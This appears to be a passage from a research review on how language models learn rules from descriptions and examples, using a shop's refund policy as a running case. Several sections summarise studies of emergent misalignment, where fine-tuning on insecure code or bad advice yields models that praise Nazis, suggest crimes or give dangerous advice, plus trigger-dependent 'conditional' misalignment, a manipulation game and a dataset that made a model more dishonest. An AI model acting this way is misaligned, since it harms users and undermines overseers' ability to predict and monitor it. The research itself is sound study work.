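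Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran a cleaner version in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and on questions with answers. Each definition linked a string to a person ("xyz" is Cleopatra), and the questions used the string in place of the person's name (What did xyz do? Queen). Each definition began with one of two random strings used as tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did.

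In the second stage the model trained on new definitions with both tags, and on no questions. All of these definitions were correct for the purposes of the test. Afterwards the model answered questions better about the strings whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Since the second stage had no questions, nothing in it rewarded this difference. The training loss was practically the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

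The tag could also influence the model more than the examples did. In one variant, the reliable tag was right for 95% of the people in the first stage. The model then learned that tag's wrong definitions more than the other tag's right ones, even though the data contained questions and answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. Meinke and Evans found that examples outweighed descriptions, but their descriptions had no record of being right.

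One of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' two hypotheses for why this happens concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. After the first stage, the gradient from a new definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradient from questions about that person, before the model had trained on either. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers. This bears on the puzzle raised by Cook and colleagues' two losses, that training on the text of a rule has no direct connection with the replies. If the gradients line up, earlier examples have created a connection.

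The team does not regard the matter as settled. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as the gradient account predicts, but they also made the model worse overall. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better with definitions carrying a third tag it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable tag, and the team has no explanation for this. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the reversal curse. When the experimenters put the definitions in the prompt instead of the training data, the model used them, but the difference between tags disappeared.

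*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same behavior as inference to the best explanation, in which the model comes to treat one source as reliable because that would explain the examples. This describes the behavior but not how the weights change.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether more authoritative-looking documents work better. They rewrote their documents about false facts so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented but believable, or absent. None of these changes had a strong effect, though replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat. This is compatible with the earlier result, because their documents all agreed with each other and no examples showed that well-known names were more often right. For the shop, this suggests that an impressive signature on the memo would do little, while a heading under which earlier memos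 had matched the assistant's replies might do more. Nobody has tested this on a rule of conduct.

### What a description is worth in examples

Some recent work puts a price on descriptions by counting the examples they replace. Cook and colleagues did so for descriptions that appear only in training. They generated short Python functions that do arithmetic on whole numbers and gave each an invented name. The description of a function was its code, and a demonstration was a word problem that uses it, with the answer. They trained models in two stages:

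1. On 100 functions the model saw both the code and 30 worked problems for each, so it could learn how code relates to results.
2. On 100 other functions it saw only the code.

The test used problems about the functions from the second stage, without the code in the prompt. Training on either stage alone led to little or no improvement. After both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 37% of the problems, up from zero before training.

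For comparison, other models went through the same first stage and then trained on worked problems instead of code. One piece of code did as well as up to 100 of these problems. But the first stage itself took 3,000 worked problems, so the method saves examples only for a developer with many rules to teach. A developer with a single refund policy would need the whole first stage for that one rule, unless ordinary pretraining and chat training have already taught the model enough about how instructions relate to behavior. The near-zero score from training on code alone suggests they have not, although arithmetic on invented functions is harder than refusing a refund.

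Cook and colleagues tested both kinds of data, separately and together, by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on three variants they invented of classic ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When trained on worked examples that favored certain shifts, as examples on the web do, the model became good at those shifts and worse at others. Training on the cipher's code gave more even performance, and training on the code and the lopsided examples together gave the best results. Similarly, if nearly all of the shop's old chats are about returns in the first week, the model would learn little from them about day 29, and the memo could supply the missing information.

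Nguyen and colleagues study an ideal learner that gets the description in its prompt. They measure a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations the learner would need without it to make equally small errors. The learner has to predict a number from five input numbers by finding the five weights that link the inputs to the output. A description gives a guess for each weight, with precision c, the inverse of the guess's variance.

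If the description is always about the right task, a learner given only the description has an expected error of d/c, where d is the number of weights. A learner that starts with almost no information and sees t demonstrations without a description has an expected error of d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, which is 106 demonstrations for c = 100 and d = 5. After 100 demonstrations, adding the description still reduces the error as much as 103 more demonstrations would, so the examples do little to make it redundant.

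Other descriptions change value sharply as examples arrive:

| Description | Worth with no demonstrations | Worth after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, covers all five weights, always about the right task | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, covers three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |
| Precise, but about the wrong task one time in ten | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague, always about the right task | 4.7 | 0.45 |

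The partial description helps little at first because nearly all of the learner's error comes from the two weights it leaves open. Once demonstrations teach the learner those two, the description's precision on the other three starts to help. Similarly, a refund memo that covers the time limit but not opened goods becomes more useful once examples show how to handle opened goods.

A description that is wrong one time in ten is less useful for a different reason. Without demonstrations, the learner can't tell whether the description is wrong this time, so it moves its guess only nine tenths of the way toward it. In the numbers Nguyen and colleagues use, the expected squared error is 50 with no description, 0.05 with a description that is always right, and about 9.5 with one that is right nine times in ten. Making the description more specific can't get the error below about 9.5. A few demonstrations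 can, because they show whether the description fits, and a good description then regains most of its value. They don't help a vague description in this way, because it is imprecise even when it is right.

An ideal learner is an upper limit, and real models fall short of it. Small networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained from scratch weighted descriptions by how often descriptions had been right in their training. Networks trained with one in ten descriptions wrong still partly discounted descriptions when every one in the test was right, and got only 60% of the possible benefit. The team also gave six existing language models a simpler task, guessing the next number in a series with a stated prior. Four of the six came close to the ideal use of a very precise description when they wrote out their reasoning, but all five models tested with reasoning switched off got less than a third of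 its value. When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal with reasoning but got about a fifth of the value without it.

When a model applies a rule from its training without writing anything out, the situation is probably closer to the case without reasoning, although these experiments do not test this.

### When the description is always there

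A developer could also combine the two kinds of data by pasting the rule into every training example. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, show one way this can go wrong. They trained very small models, with about 1.1 million parameters, to fill in 6-by-6 puzzles like Sudoku. Each puzzle had two to four extra rules, such as that row 6 must equal row 1 with 3 added to every cell, wrapping from 6 back to 1. One model received a code naming the rules in its input, in both training and testing. Another received two solved puzzles with the same rules, and a third received only the partly filled puzzle. The scores are the share of puzzles with every cell right.

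| Test puzzles | No information | Rules described | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| New rule, whose parts occurred together in training | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| New rule, some of whose parts never occurred together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

In the last row, the model given a correct description did much worse than the model given none, which is surprising. The rules in this row link two columns. Training included rules that link rows and other rules about columns, but none that link columns. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the model had come to depend on the description, because a model that gets a correct description with every training puzzle never needs to work out the rules from the grid. It then has no other way to find them when a description combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

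To test this, they blanked out the description on half of the training puzzles. On the new column rules, with the description present again, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, which was higher than the model given no information but lower than the one given solved examples. Accuracy on combinations of familiar rules fell by about two points. Blanking could also help by making the model less sensitive to an odd-looking description, so the result fits the crutch explanation but doesn't prove it. These models are also not language models. A large language model's training data contains most ordinary concepts in many combinations, so fewer pairings should be new to it.

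Still, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, report something similar in models that take both images and text. They trained three such models on puzzles where the model had to work out a labeling rule from a few labeled images and apply it to a new one. Accuracy on 11 other tasks rose by 8 to 18 points on average. Training on the same puzzles with the rule written in the prompt gave a much smaller gain. It also taught the model that it could ignore the examples, and in its middle and later layers the model paid less attention to the example images than it had before training.

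Inoculation prompting uses a related effect on purpose. When training data shows an unwanted trait, the developer adds a prompt to each example that describes or asks for that trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains that the prompt already inclines the model to show the trait, so training needs to change the weights less, and the model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context calls for it. Prompts work only if their meaning fits the trait. The method is also imprecise. Describing one trait, writing in Spanish, changed how much models picked up another, writing in capitals.

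The same mechanism would be a nuisance for a trait the developer wants. Suppose the shop fine-tunes on chats whose system message always contains the refund memo. The assistant already tends to follow instructions in its prompt, so the chats may teach it to follow the memo but leave it with weak habits when the memo is absent. This does no harm if the memo will always be in the prompt. If the shop wants the rule in the weights, it could leave the memo out of half of the chats, much as Gangloff and Hůla blanked out descriptions, though none of these experiments tried this on a rule of conduct. It could also train on the memo as separate documents, as Meinke and Evans did with their descriptions, which keeps the memo out of the input while the model learns to predict the assistant's replies.

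## Inferring an unstated rule from scattered examples

Suppose the shop never wrote a memo and has only a few thousand old chats in which a careful employee applied the refund rule without stating it. No single chat reveals the 30-day limit, but together they narrow it down. A model fine-tuned on these chats might learn only to answer similar customers in similar ways, or it might work out the rule and be able to state it or build it into the software for a returns kiosk.

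### What counts as inferring the rule

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call the ability to work out such a rule inductive out-of-context reasoning. Their definition starts with a hidden value z, which no document states. A function φ_T produces training documents that depend on z, and a different function φ_E produces test questions that also depend on it:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ∼ φ_T(z) and Q ∼ φ_E(z).

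A developer fine-tunes the model on the documents, then asks it the questions in Q with none of the documents in the prompt. The questions must take a different form from the documents, require knowledge from pretraining, and be impossible for the model to answer well unless it has learned z. For the shop, z is the refund rule, each document is one chat, and Q might include "What is your returns policy?"

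Keeping the documents out of the prompt rules out in-context learning. Changing the form of the questions rules out a model that has only fitted the training task, such as one that handles familiar refunds correctly but could not write the rule down. Each document holds a small part of the evidence, whereas every description of Pangolin in the chatbot experiments gave the whole rule.

A model can also be right by luck. If it tends to answer "x + 14" when asked to define an unfamiliar function, it will sometimes be right about a function that does compute x + 14. So for most free-form questions, the team measured a baseline by also asking about other names and counting how often the model gave the same answer. For many multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning.

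### Five hidden values

The team built five tasks and ran them mainly on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | Hidden value | What one training example contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | The real city behind a code such as "City 50337" | Its distance or compass direction from a known city | 25,225 |
| Functions | The formula behind a random six-letter name | Usually the output for one input | 96,000 |
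| Coins | How often a named coin lands heads | One flip | 6,000 |
| Mixture of functions | Which two of five formulas are in use | Three inputs with their outputs, and no name | 6,000 |
| Parity | The values, 0 or 1, of eight named variables | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | 32,000 |

In the city task, the codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known one. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The team made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away and adding random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. The fine-tuned models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, and they named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. When choosing among five dishes, four of them from neighboring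 countries, they put 57% probability on the right local dish, compared with 20% for guessing.

The function task used 19 formulas, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. Fine-tuning never included a definition of any of them, yet the models could write correct Python code for most of the simple ones, though not on every attempt. They could also work backwards from an output to an input, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse applies to arbitrary pairings of names, whereas a model that has identified a formula can invert it with arithmetic it already knows. The models also learned a second set of formulas with large constants, such as x + 883, so they weren't just recognizing formulas common in pretraining data. They were much weaker at applying one function to another's output, beating the baseline by only 6 points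 even though their training included such combinations for eight of the functions.

A name like "City 50337" gives the model something to attach its conclusions to and hints that there is something to learn. The mixture task gave the model no such name. Each document came from one of two formulas, chosen at random, and nothing in it named the formula or mentioned that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick both formulas from a list of five, it did poorly, but better than the baseline.

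In the parity task, the model has to combine many constraints to work out the value of any one variable. Learning that four binary variables have an even sum, for example, still leaves eight of the 16 possible sets of values. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two Llama 3 models also beat the baseline.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the team ran on both models. On all but the cities task, it was no better at the training itself, so its advantage there came from using what it had learned.

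### How many flips a model has to pool

In the coin task, we can calculate how much evidence the model must have combined. Each training run included two fair coins, one coin that favored heads, and one that favored tails. The bias was 0.7 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half. Each training document reported one flip of one coin.

One flip barely helps to tell the two biases apart. If both are equally likely beforehand, a head raises the probability that the bias is 0.8 from 50% to 53%, and a tail lowers it to 40%.

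After n flips of a coin with bias p, the share of heads roughly follows a normal distribution with mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). The square root of 0.7 × 0.3 is 0.458, and the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 is 0.4. Suppose we judge the coin to be the 0.8 one whenever the share of heads exceeds a cutoff t, and accept a 10% chance of error for either coin. In a normal distribution, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so t must satisfy

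t = 0.7 + 1.28 × 0.458/√n = 0.8 − 1.28 × 0.4/√n.

This gives √n = 1.28 × 0.858/0.1 ≈ 11, so n is about 121 and the cutoff is about 75% heads. Treutlein and colleagues computed the probabilities numerically and got 122. Cutting the error to 5% takes 200 flips.

The training data contained 1,500 flips of each coin, enough to estimate its bias. When asked whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100, all the models favored 80, but those trained on the 0.8 coins favored it more strongly. The team could tell which bias a model had trained on from the strength of this preference in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all eight GPT-4 runs. A single answer was therefore a poor guide to the coin's bias, but the model's probabilities usually revealed it.

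With only 24 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. By the same calculation, even that rate would require almost 30 flips, so the models must have combined many documents. They also exaggerated the coins' biases on the training task, predicting heads about 82% of the time for a 0.7 coin and 97% of the time for a 0.8 coin. The general preference for 80 might therefore accurately reflect what the models had learned, but the results were inconclusive when the team rescored the answers on that assumption.

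### Inference in training or at the moment of answering

The model could make the inference during fine-tuning or while answering. Each fine-tuning update could move "City 50337" closer to whatever the model already associates with Paris, because that improves its predictions for all the distances at once. Alternatively, the model could store the distances separately during fine-tuning, then recall several and triangulate as it answers.

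To find out which is more likely, the team put the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them. The model saw up to 200 examples relevant to the question and had to answer without written reasoning. It essentially failed on the city, coin and parity tasks. It beat the baseline on both function tasks but did worse than the fine-tuned models. A model that cannot identify the city from distances in its prompt is unlikely to identify it from distances it must first recall. The inference therefore probably happens during training, so the model's weights already contain something like "City 50337 is Paris" when it is asked the question.

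This is indirect evidence, since the team did not examine the weights. Fine-tuning also used far more examples, around 5,000 per hidden city, although going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little or no difference. GPT-4 models did better with examples in the prompt than GPT-3.5, and the team had chosen tasks to showcase fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite ranking for invented facts. Their tests depended on a few explicit statements, whereas the coin and city tasks require averaging over many weak observations, and a long series of small weight updates may be better suited to that.

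In the shop's case, training-time inference would mean that the model infers a rule while it trains on the chats, whether or not anyone asks for it. A developer who reads the chats one at a time would not see that rule, which is why Treutlein and colleagues present their result as a problem for monitoring what models learn.

### Where the inference fails

Results varied a lot between similar cases. The models wrote the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. They often answered x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. They had trouble with formulas that combine two steps, such as 3x + 2. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of text that Python prints for a function object. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that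 the ability was too unreliable to matter in situations relevant to safety. Models have improved a lot since, so their conclusion is better read as a description of GPT-3.5 than as a lasting limit.

When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 concluded that it was Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The team therefore used only famous cities. What the model had learned in pretraining overrode the evidence in the examples, and a shop with an unusual rule will probably face a similar problem. If most shops in the pretraining data refuse all opened goods, a model may well infer that rule from chats that support a narrower one.

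A rough way to think about this is Bayes' rule, though fine-tuning does not literally compute it:

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

After training on data D, the plausibility of a hidden rule z depends on its prior plausibility, p(z), multiplied by the probability that z gives to each reply yᵢ in its context xᵢ. With 1,500 flips, this product easily distinguishes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. If two rules give every reply the same probability, no number of examples can distinguish them, and their relative plausibility depends only on p(z).

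### Learning more than the examples were meant to teach

Each of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks had one right answer, but real demonstrations are consistent with multiple rules, some of which cover much more than the demonstrated behavior.

In a mild case from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on requests to name a kind of bird. The answers were 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, the model then took on a 19th-century persona even on subjects unrelated to birds. The data perfectly fit both a narrow rule, that the assistant uses Audubon's names for birds, and a broad one, that it is speaking in the 19th century. A person reading the list might notice both, but would probably expect a fine-tuned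 assistant to learn the narrow one. The effect was much weaker in models with downloadable weights.

The better-known case is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also by Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not mention the holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. "Emergent misalignment" refers to this spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to many others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

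Two control datasets suggest that the broad misalignment comes from what the model infers from the examples. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause the problem. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Those models also showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The assistant's replies were identical to the original ones, so the difference must come from what the replies imply about the assistant. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who requests it, but secretly giving it to someone who wanted working software suggests an assistant that means harm.

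*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one GPT-4o model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the model's own answers, had the same effect when the grader rewarded inaccurate ones. Since a reward is a single number and carries far less detail than thousands of written replies, the team thinks the broad trait must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

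### Why the broad rule wins

The OpenAI team looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found a component that became more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

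This suggests why a model does not stop at the narrow rule. Pretraining text contains many characters who do harm, and they tend to do it in more than one area of life. Making such a character more active raises the probability of insecure code and so lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the character's other habits. In terms of Bayes' rule, "harms the people it works for" starts out more plausible than "writes insecure code and is otherwise kind", and the examples don't make the second explanation any more plausible relative to the first. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a related finding by Soligo and colleagues that fine-tuning reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also tried several schedules for changing the size of the training steps, to see whether one would lead to the narrow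 rule, but none produced a meaningfully better-behaved model at the same or lower training loss.

A competing explanation is that fine-tuning simply wears away the model's safety training, whatever the examples imply. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, but so did the most upvoted answers, to a lesser degree, and it is hard to see what malicious character a model could infer from good chemistry answers. But this explanation does not explain why training on secure code was harmless. The OpenAI team also got about as much misalignment from supervised fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had little to wear away. Both effects probably occur, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls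 it an open question why narrow data generalizes so broadly.

### When the broad inference happens

The share of bad data needed to produce misalignment depends on the type of data and on how the effect is measured. In the OpenAI experiments, which used 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but the code datasets needed 75% insecure code for a mild effect. The toxic persona component became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment questions at that level.

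In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats, then asked it the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a reminder of the coding data. The rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

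Another of their datasets consisted of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the training recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. The rule it learned correctly stayed tied to fish and the sea, but was too broad, extending from poisoned food to bad behavior in general.

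GPT-4.1 models trained on the control with legitimate requests also behaved well on the standard questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues worded the questions to resemble the classroom requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. So the earlier conclusion, that a good reason for the request prevents the broad inference, holds for standard questions but only partly for questions that look like the training data.

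Contrasting examples can also change what a model infers without narrowing it. In Clarke and colleagues' version of the bird experiment, all the requests for old bird names came from one user name. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, showed the 19th-century persona in only 8.1% of its answers to that user. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same thing and got current names raised the rate to 71.9% for the first user, while it stayed low for everyone else. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When the bird question and the user's name appear together in every example, the data doesn't distinguish which one goes with the old-fashioned answers, and the model tends to associate them with the question. The contrasting examples rule out the question, so the model associates the answers with the name instead, and the persona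 appears in that user's other conversations.

Adding cases to exclude a rival rule, as Section 1 advises, can therefore suggest another wrong rule. Suppose all the shop's refusals come from chats in its phone app. If the owner adds a batch of refunds from the website to show that most returns are fine, the model may learn to be strict with app users. The new cases should differ from the old ones in the feature that matters, here the opened headphones, and in as little else as possible.

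The form of the examples also matters, at least in the prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two ways of showing a model eight pieces of harmful advice before an unrelated question. Risky financial advice led to misaligned answers in 32.4% of scored cases when it was formatted as the assistant's earlier replies, but in only 0.7% when the same text was formatted as documents. For bad sports advice, the rates were 33.8% and 1.0%. Models seem to infer their own character much more from what the assistant has said than from other text they have read. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the document format would also limit misalignment in training.

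Measurement problems make all these rates less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points to evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, much as 35 short training steps on secure code had in the OpenAI team's report. After the researchers evened out a surface difference between the datasets while keeping the meaning the same, the models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned as training alternated. They list response length among the things future experiments should control. The difference between the insecure code and its controls remains,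 but these problems are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

### Guessing the inference in advance

Before training on last year's chats, the shop's owner would like to know what else the model will learn from them, but people are bad at predicting this. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one model on 98 examples of an assistant naming a favorite team from a coastal US state, and another on 99 examples with Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers did change from the original model's, but in much the same way. For example, both supported gun rights more strongly, and both supported abortion. The training may have taught them to express opinions, which the original model avoided. It may also have made them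 less coherent, since the coastal model in particular often failed to give a sensible reason for its answers.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically how well people and a language model can predict the effects of training data. They used automated methods to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behavior elsewhere. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly picked out a behavior that the data would cause. Guessing would give 50%, and a frontier language model scored 86%.

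The problem also appears in datasets that researchers didn't design to show it. Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset of business skills, part of the training data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, made the model more dishonest. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an open model, Tülu3, that learned from its regular training data to reject true statements about inventions when they were written in a particular style. The style was unrelated to whether a statement was true, just as the price of the kettle was unrelated to the refund. Adding unrelated text before the statement made the model reject it less often, so a test that puts each question inside a long conversation could miss this behavior. The shop would do better to test its assistant on short questions worded like its old chats as well as on unrelated ones, and to ask another model beforehand what the chats might teach.

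## Models describing behavior they were trained into

After training the assistant on last year's chats, the shop's owner could ask it what it does. If the examples fit several rules, as the kettle, lamp and headphones did, an accurate answer might show which one the model learned.

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether models can describe behavior they were trained into. In one of its datasets, the reply always takes the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward instead of a smaller certain one. No example labels an option as risky or safe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one of the test questions: "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" The model answered "Risk-seeking". A model trained on insecure code can likewise state that its code is insecure,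 according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A third dataset used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a person to say a chosen word, such as "ring", without saying it or revealing the aim. *Out-of-Context Abduction* classes such results as inductive out-of-context reasoning. The hidden value that the model infers in these cases is its own policy.

### Three readings of one answer

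Suppose the assistant, fine-tuned on the old chats, answers "I don't refund opened headphones." It may be stating a rule about the world that it inferred from the chats, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 is Paris. It may instead be reporting its own behavior, or repeating a general belief about AI assistants, such as that they enforce store policy. The answer is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires a control.

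| Readings to separate | Control |
|---|---|
| Own behavior or a general belief about assistants | Train the model toward values that no general belief predicts, or ask the same question about AI assistants in general |
| Own behavior or an inferred rule about the world | Let a second model learn from a record of the first model's behavior, and see whether it predicts that behavior equally well |
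| An inferred rule about the world or a general belief | Ask the same question before fine-tuning |

The lottery experiment is fairly good evidence that the models' self-descriptions don't just come from general beliefs about assistants. Models trained toward safe choices call themselves cautious, while those trained toward risky choices call themselves risk-seeking, and no single belief about assistants would produce both answers.

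Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, built a stricter version with preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who shops for condos and a Thor who shops for refrigerators. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, and each character had five random weights between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

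ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's score on attribute i and ωᵢ is the character's weight for it. Macbeth might therefore dislike floor space and high ceilings. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, and the weights themselves never appeared in the data.

The team then had the models make new choices and estimated their actual weights from those choices. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general beliefs about what buyers want cannot explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 explains only about 29% of the variation, which is too little to recover any one weight reliably.

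This design does less to separate the model's own behavior from a rule about the world. The model is prompted to imagine that it is Macbeth, so an accurate report could reflect knowledge about a character, of the same kind as knowledge about a city. Plunkett and colleagues add that fine-tuning may have taught the model the accurate description as a side effect, without the model examining its own processing.

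Binder and colleagues (2024) used a second model as the control. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behavior. However, a model could do this by computing the answer it would give and reporting some feature of it, which is a narrower ability than knowing its general tendencies.

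### How one added vector could produce the answer

Most of these experiments on open models fine-tune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. A layer of the network multiplies its input x, a list of k numbers, by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = (W + (α/r) BA) x.

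B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r is the adapter's rank, and α sets the strength of the addition. If d and k are both 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the formula becomes

h = Wx + α(a·x)b.

The adapter can only add a multiple of the vector b, whatever the input. If a·x is about the same for all inputs, the adapter adds nearly the same vector every time, so it acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations.

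Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that even rank-64 adapters can work in much this way. They trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices and on Treutlein and colleagues' tasks with cities and functions. They then recorded the vector that a single-layer adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along the same line. When they extracted a single vector from the adapter and added it to the original model, it still produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably in the function task. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks.

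For the risky choices, their hypothesis implies the following steps:

1. The model already has an internal representation of risk from pretraining, and uses it both when choosing between options and when choosing words.
2. Adding a vector related to risk makes the riskier option likelier in every training example, so training settles on such a vector.
3. The vector does not depend on the input, so it is also present when a user asks a question unlike the training examples.
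4. When the question is whether the model prefers risk or safety, the vector makes "risk" the likelier word.

For the model trained on safe choices, the words the vector most directly promoted included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", as well as Chinese and Kannada words for less or reduced. The vectors for cities and functions had no such readable meaning. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the model's activations for "London" minus its activations for the code name. Repeated training runs produced dissimilar vectors. Many different vectors can apparently have the same effect, so a developer can't generally identify the learned rule by inspecting the vector.

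The team added the vectors in different places for rules about the world and for the model's own behavior, which gives some support to the distinction between the two. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so it changed what the model associated with that name. For risk, they added it at the last token before the reply, whatever the question was about, so it changed how the model answered.

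Bozoukov and colleagues extended the vector account to all three original settings, using a different open model for each type of task. Each score is the share of answers that a grader counted as accurate self-description.

| Fine-tuning method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Hidden word "ring" | Hidden word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
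| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| One vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

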